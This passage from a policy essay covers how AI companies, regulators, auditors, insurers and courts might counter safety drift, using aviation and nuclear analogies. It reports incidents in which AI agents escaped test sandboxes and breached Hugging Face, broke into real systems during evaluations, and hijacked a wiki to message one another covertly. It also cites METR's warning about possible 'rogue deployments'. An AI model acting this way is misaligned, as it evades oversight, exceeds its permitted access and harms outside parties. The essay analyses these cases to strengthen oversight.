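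Anthropic deserves credit for these earlier measures because it took them before any of its incidents became public. During the April freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in its training mix and put those tasks back only once they were fixed. But Anthropic concedes that the spring security effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where its models were breaking into real systems. A company that pauses to increase its safety margin will naturally work on the dangers it already sees.

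Most of the other halts followed an incident. The clearest exception is OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August, when it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. That rule was written in advance, and OpenAI acted on it before Astra had caused any known harm. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier, though that breach must have made the decision easier.

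None of the halts in the table took an agent away from customers. They show that both companies will interrupt research and testing, sometimes for weeks. They give little evidence of whether either company would withdraw a popular paid feature, as an error budget might require.

Most of the restart conditions were also technical, such as better isolation and new classifiers. Kroll and colleagues would expect these to help less than the companies hope if the same people still make the decisions under the same pressure. OpenAI's rules about who can stop a run and Anthropic's criteria for dismissing a warning address that problem more directly.

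### Margin that turns into speed

Rasmussen objected to such measures because people use the added safety to work faster. Anthropic's training tasks are an example. The company improved its monitoring with each generation of models, from a few classifiers to an automated review of every task. But by spring 2026, it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them.

The queueing example shows how quickly growth in requests can erase an improvement. Suppose new tools let the test team finish a test in one day instead of two. With the same number of requests, the team is busy 40% of the time, and the wait falls from eight days to about 16 hours. If requests then rise to 2.25 times their old number, the team is busy 90% of the time and the wait is nine days, one day longer than before the new tools.

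The team gains something, because it now tests more than twice as much, but it has no margin left for surprises. To have that margin, the company must limit the work as well as speed up the checks. Anthropic's April freeze limited the work for a month. A lasting limit would let teams add tasks only as fast as reviewers could check them with time to spare.

Error budgets encourage teams to use them up. Reliability engineers often take an unused allowance as a sign that a team could release faster, which makes sense for short outages that users soon forget but less sense for unauthorized actions, some of which nobody can undo. A company could let the unused part expire each month, and lower the allowance from ten to six if a feature regularly uses only four. Teams might then feel penalized for good results, so the company would have to watch for underreporting.

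People don't always use up all of an added safety margin. Business customers shipped more code with auto mode, for example, but the extra code probably used up only a small part of auto mode's safety benefit. Rasmussen's objection justifies measuring how much of an added margin remains after six months, but it is a weak reason not to add one.

### The problem of stopping alone

A company that stops by itself may hand its customers, and its lead, to a rival that takes less care. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on how much work moves and how much worse the rival is. Suppose a company's agents cause serious accidents at a rate *a* for each unit of work, and the rival's agents do so at a rate *b*. If the company stops and a share *f* of its work moves to the rival, the total number of accidents falls as long as

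*fb* < *a*.

If the rival's agents are twice as dangerous as the company's own, stopping reduces accidents as long as less than half the work moves to the rival. A company also tends to stop when it has just discovered that its own agents are more dangerous than it thought. If they are as dangerous as the rival's, stopping reduces accidents even if nearly all the work moves.

Few business customers could replace an agent within two weeks, so *f* is probably small for a short halt, but it grows if the halt lasts for months. The objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a stop to repair a specific fault.

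The calculation covers agents already in use. A company that stops racing to build more capable models may lose influence over how others use the technology, and no simple formula can measure that loss. Still, two weeks is only about a quarter of the time between OpenAI's launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Astra set benchmark records in September despite the August pause.

This is a weak test, because OpenAI didn't really stop alone. Anthropic paused some of its own training around the same time, and it had halted its cybersecurity evaluations two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. In this case, one company's public admission of a problem led its closest rival to stop and look for the same problem, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

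Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within one company, which means putting safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the industry. It presents its own halts as pacing within one company. It wants companies to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible, with government involved. The distinction is reasonable, but a company can also use it as an excuse not to pause, by describing any expensive pause as something the whole industry should do together.

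As a safeguard, a company should require any manager who opposes a halt because of a rival to estimate how much work would move to the rival during the halt and how much more dangerous the rival's agents are than its own. The company should keep the estimate with its record of overrides. If few customers move during the next halt, the argument should carry less weight when a later halt is considered.

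## Pressure from regulators, auditors, courts and rivals

A company that pauses its own work can't make its rivals pause too, and it has little financial reason to prevent harm that falls on strangers. Courts and insurers can make it pay for more of that harm, and a rule that binds every company removes the advantage of being the first to cut safety work. How much outsiders slow safety drift depends on what they can see, how fast they act and what they can stop.

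| Outside force | What it can see | How fast it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents and models it demands | Months | Sale of a model in the EU |
| US states with reporting laws | What companies report | Days for a report, much longer for a penalty | Little directly |
| Auditors | What the company agrees to show | Weeks or months | Nothing, unless a rule gives their findings force |
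| Accident investigators | Nearly everything, after the event | A year or more | Nothing directly |
| Courts | Internal records, after a lawsuit or subpoena | Years | Specific conduct, by court order |
| Insurers | What applicants disclose | At each renewal | Coverage |
| Agreements among rivals | What members can verify | Unknown | Whatever members agree to stop |

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, and Article 93 lets it ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before August, regulators depended on companies offering access, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

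The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales, or about 11 days' worth. A fine that large could easily outweigh the gain from launching a week early, but only if the company expects the Commission to find out and act.

So far the Commission has moved more slowly than the companies. Foo reported for Reuters that it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. By late August it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

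The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. OpenAI had released two flagship models in the four and a half months since its disclosure.

It is also unclear whether the act covers what happened. The act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not on the market, but the exemption does not cover real-world testing (MLex, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether it covers an agent that escapes from a closed test into real systems. The act's reporting and security duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI describes the main model in the attack as an internal research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI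 says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, was also involved. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies win this argument, the EU's powers will not cover the stage at which the most serious warning signs of 2026 appeared.

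The act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice gives companies that sign it 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, largely to pass messages to one another. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the duty to report made any difference.

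### State laws that mostly wait for harm

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

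Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside all four categories. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and states that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems more accurate on this point, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increased risk of catastrophe is the harder condition to meet.

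When an incident does qualify in California, the company normally has 15 days to report it. The report needs to include little more than the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The public can't obtain the report through a records request. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

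These laws therefore produce few reports of near misses, which are the most useful evidence of drift. In the release example, practice stops short of the boundary only if people report and act on more than a quarter of near misses. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behavior and security failures even when nobody was hurt. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report only what its assessments find has a reason not to assess risks thoroughly.

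California may widen its law. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, gave officials until 16 November to make recommendations on placing independent auditors inside AI companies, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making loss-of-control incidents reportable. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the recommendations were not yet public on 17 November and that new California laws usually take effect the following January.

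Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The state laws don't include the power to block a release, but if Congress overrode them and federal agencies rarely used that power, companies could face less outside pressure than before.

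### Auditors who depend on an invitation

Auditors can see far more than regulators have seen so far. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR published this finding before the breach at Hugging Face became public, so an outside review can provide a warning in time.

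METR has also checked Anthropic's claims several times. In March it reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what Anthropic had left out of the public version. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

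The most important review was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. In a separate review in November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

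Five days after the assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The timing suggests that the assessment may have had some influence, but Anthropic was also preparing its stock market listing and had to describe its risks to investors.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up progress could worsen the race. But readers then have to trust METR on the central point, and the company under review decides how much they can check. A government body could read the full version and publish a judgment on whether each redaction was necessary. METR did something similar in March, but in its review of the February report it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out its non-public evidence.

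Besides receiving documents, an independent auditor has to choose the questions, see raw records, interview staff who won't be punished for answering, and publish without the company's approval. METR's investigation at OpenAI fell short of this because its agreement excluded the company's response to the incident. An auditor who depends on the company for future invitations also has a reason to soften its criticism. A law requiring audits would weaken that incentive, but AI companies won't be required to use the auditors that California plans to certify.

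A reviewer's funding matters for the same reason. METR takes no payment from the companies for its reviews, though it accepts free use of their models. The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose results Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

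In one experiment, researchers randomly chose a group of industrial plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with pollution limits, and the plants then polluted less. The effect might differ for AI audits, which involve much more judgment than measuring smoke. But an AI regulator could copy the arrangement by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors itself.

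### What aviation does with near misses and crashes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removes names and other identifying details, then shares the safety lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

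ASRS has received more than two million reports. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. Researchers can't say how much ASRS contributed to this safety record, because collision-warning equipment, engines and training also improved.

Reports help only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when helicopters and airliners came unusually close there, including 85 when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. A reporting system for AI would need someone with a duty to look for such patterns and the authority to respond.

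A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It can demand records but can't write rules or issue fines, and it has no stake in defending the FAA's earlier decisions. The FAA must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and regulators and companies have adopted about four in five of them. Federal law bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

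AI has no independent safety board. OpenAI worked with METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike on its account of the Hugging Face breach, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). These investigators had expertise, but OpenAI chose them and agreed the limits of their work. A safety board would set its own scope and could ask the on-call staff why they let the June test continue.

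Such a board would need the power to order a company to preserve its logs and the exact model and test environment, so that investigators could rerun the incident as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 transcript. It would also need to publish early findings, because an AI company might replace the model several times before a final report appeared. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, but it issues a preliminary report after about a month and can make urgent recommendations at any time.

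Anonymous reporting would be harder to copy from aviation. Hundreds of thousands of American pilots fly broadly similar aircraft, so removing the name from a report is enough to hide most of them. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and anyone in the field might recognize the company from a description of its test server. An AI reporting system could withhold technical details for some months, or combine several similar reports into one warning. It would also have to protect the engineer from the employer, and the employer from a penalty for reporting promptly, but it should not protect either of them for hiding an incident.

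### Liability and insurance

Unlike a safety rule, liability for accidents doesn't require a regulator to know which test the company should have run. But it works only up to the amount the company can pay, a limit the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a company with $20 billion takes a 1% risk of an accident. If the accident would cause $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, and the company expects to pay all of it. If it would cause $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $200 million, or 2%, because it can't pay more than it has. Relative to the harm, liability therefore gives companies the least incentive to prevent the largest disasters. That incentive also depends on victims proving what happened, which is hard when an agent has acted through several other companies' systems.

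An insurer can add pressure earlier, since it has a reason to check a customer's safeguards before anything goes wrong. But it needs data on past losses to set a price, and there is none for AI catastrophes. One bad model could also lead thousands of customers to claim at once. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That amount might cover many ordinary accidents, but it is far less than the losses in the example.

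Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US operators buy private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings can affect what a plant pays for insurance. The pool is still far too small for the worst accidents. Japan's government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ten times that amount.

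The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another approach in 2024, in which courts would award extra damages for small accidents that could have become uninsurable disasters. If one incident in 100 of some type would cause $100 billion of harm that nobody could pay for, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for each of the others. The company would then pay for the risk before a disaster happened. However, a judge would have to estimate how often such incidents become disasters, and no one has good data for that.

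Weil's proposal would also make it expensive for companies to admit near misses, which conflicts with no-fault reporting. Aviation reduces this conflict by letting victims sue while keeping the investigators' conclusions out of court. An AI law could do the same, and sharply raise damages for companies that failed to report. The EU has taken a small step in this direction by clarifying that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

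Legal proceedings can also reveal records that would otherwise stay private. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and that 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Internal emails and old test plans could show whether a company used to be more careful. But companies that fear lawsuits may tell staff to write less down, which would make drift harder to detect.

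### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If every company would be safer racing less, the obvious remedy is an agreement between them. Several industry leaders called for a slower pace in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety measures. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

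In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough on its own.

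Antitrust law would be a serious obstacle to an agreement among AI companies to slow down. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

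Amodei and Altman may each be right about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share descriptions of attacks, test methods and incidents without an antitrust waiver if they keep prices and launch plans out of the discussion. A joint limit on training or release dates is much riskier. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share safety information but probably wouldn't help them agree on joint limits.

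Companies are allowed to ask jointly for a law, however, and a government limit avoids most of the antitrust problem and makes cheating riskier. A voluntary pact would need a way to verify what happens inside each company, because in the two-company example restraint is harder to sustain the longer a rival takes to notice a cut. Neither a pact among American companies nor an American law would bind developers in China, so a long slowdown would eventually need an international agreement as well.

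### Rules that favor large companies or paperwork

Critics object that such rules protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 20% for a startup with $50 million. Europe's data protection law provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after enforcement began in 2018, websites dropped small technology suppliers more often than large ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it persisted in advertising.

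Large companies have also begun asking for stricter rules. In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have learned from the breach, or realized that it could meet requirements that a new competitor could not. Expertise also moves between the companies and those who advise on regulating them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out the California law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

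Lawmakers can reduce the burden on startups by exempting small companies. California reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the startup in the example would be exempt from them. But a small company can still build a dangerous agent, and small companies are the least able to pay for an accident. Requiring them to carry insurance would cover some of the damage, but it would also make it harder to enter the market.

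A size limit is a weaker answer to the objection about paperwork. A company can publish a long framework, file every report on time and still launch as fast as before. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues also see California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but they want government to verify what companies disclose.

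Their argument is convincing only if someone verifies the reports. Otherwise, an honest company that reports 20 near misses looks worse than a careless one that reports two, and the law rewards companies for not reporting. A regulator could check a sample of each company's logs against its reports, and ask for the dates on which a required review delayed or changed a launch. If a company has filed 50 reviews and can't name one such date, the reviews probably don't affect its launch decisions.
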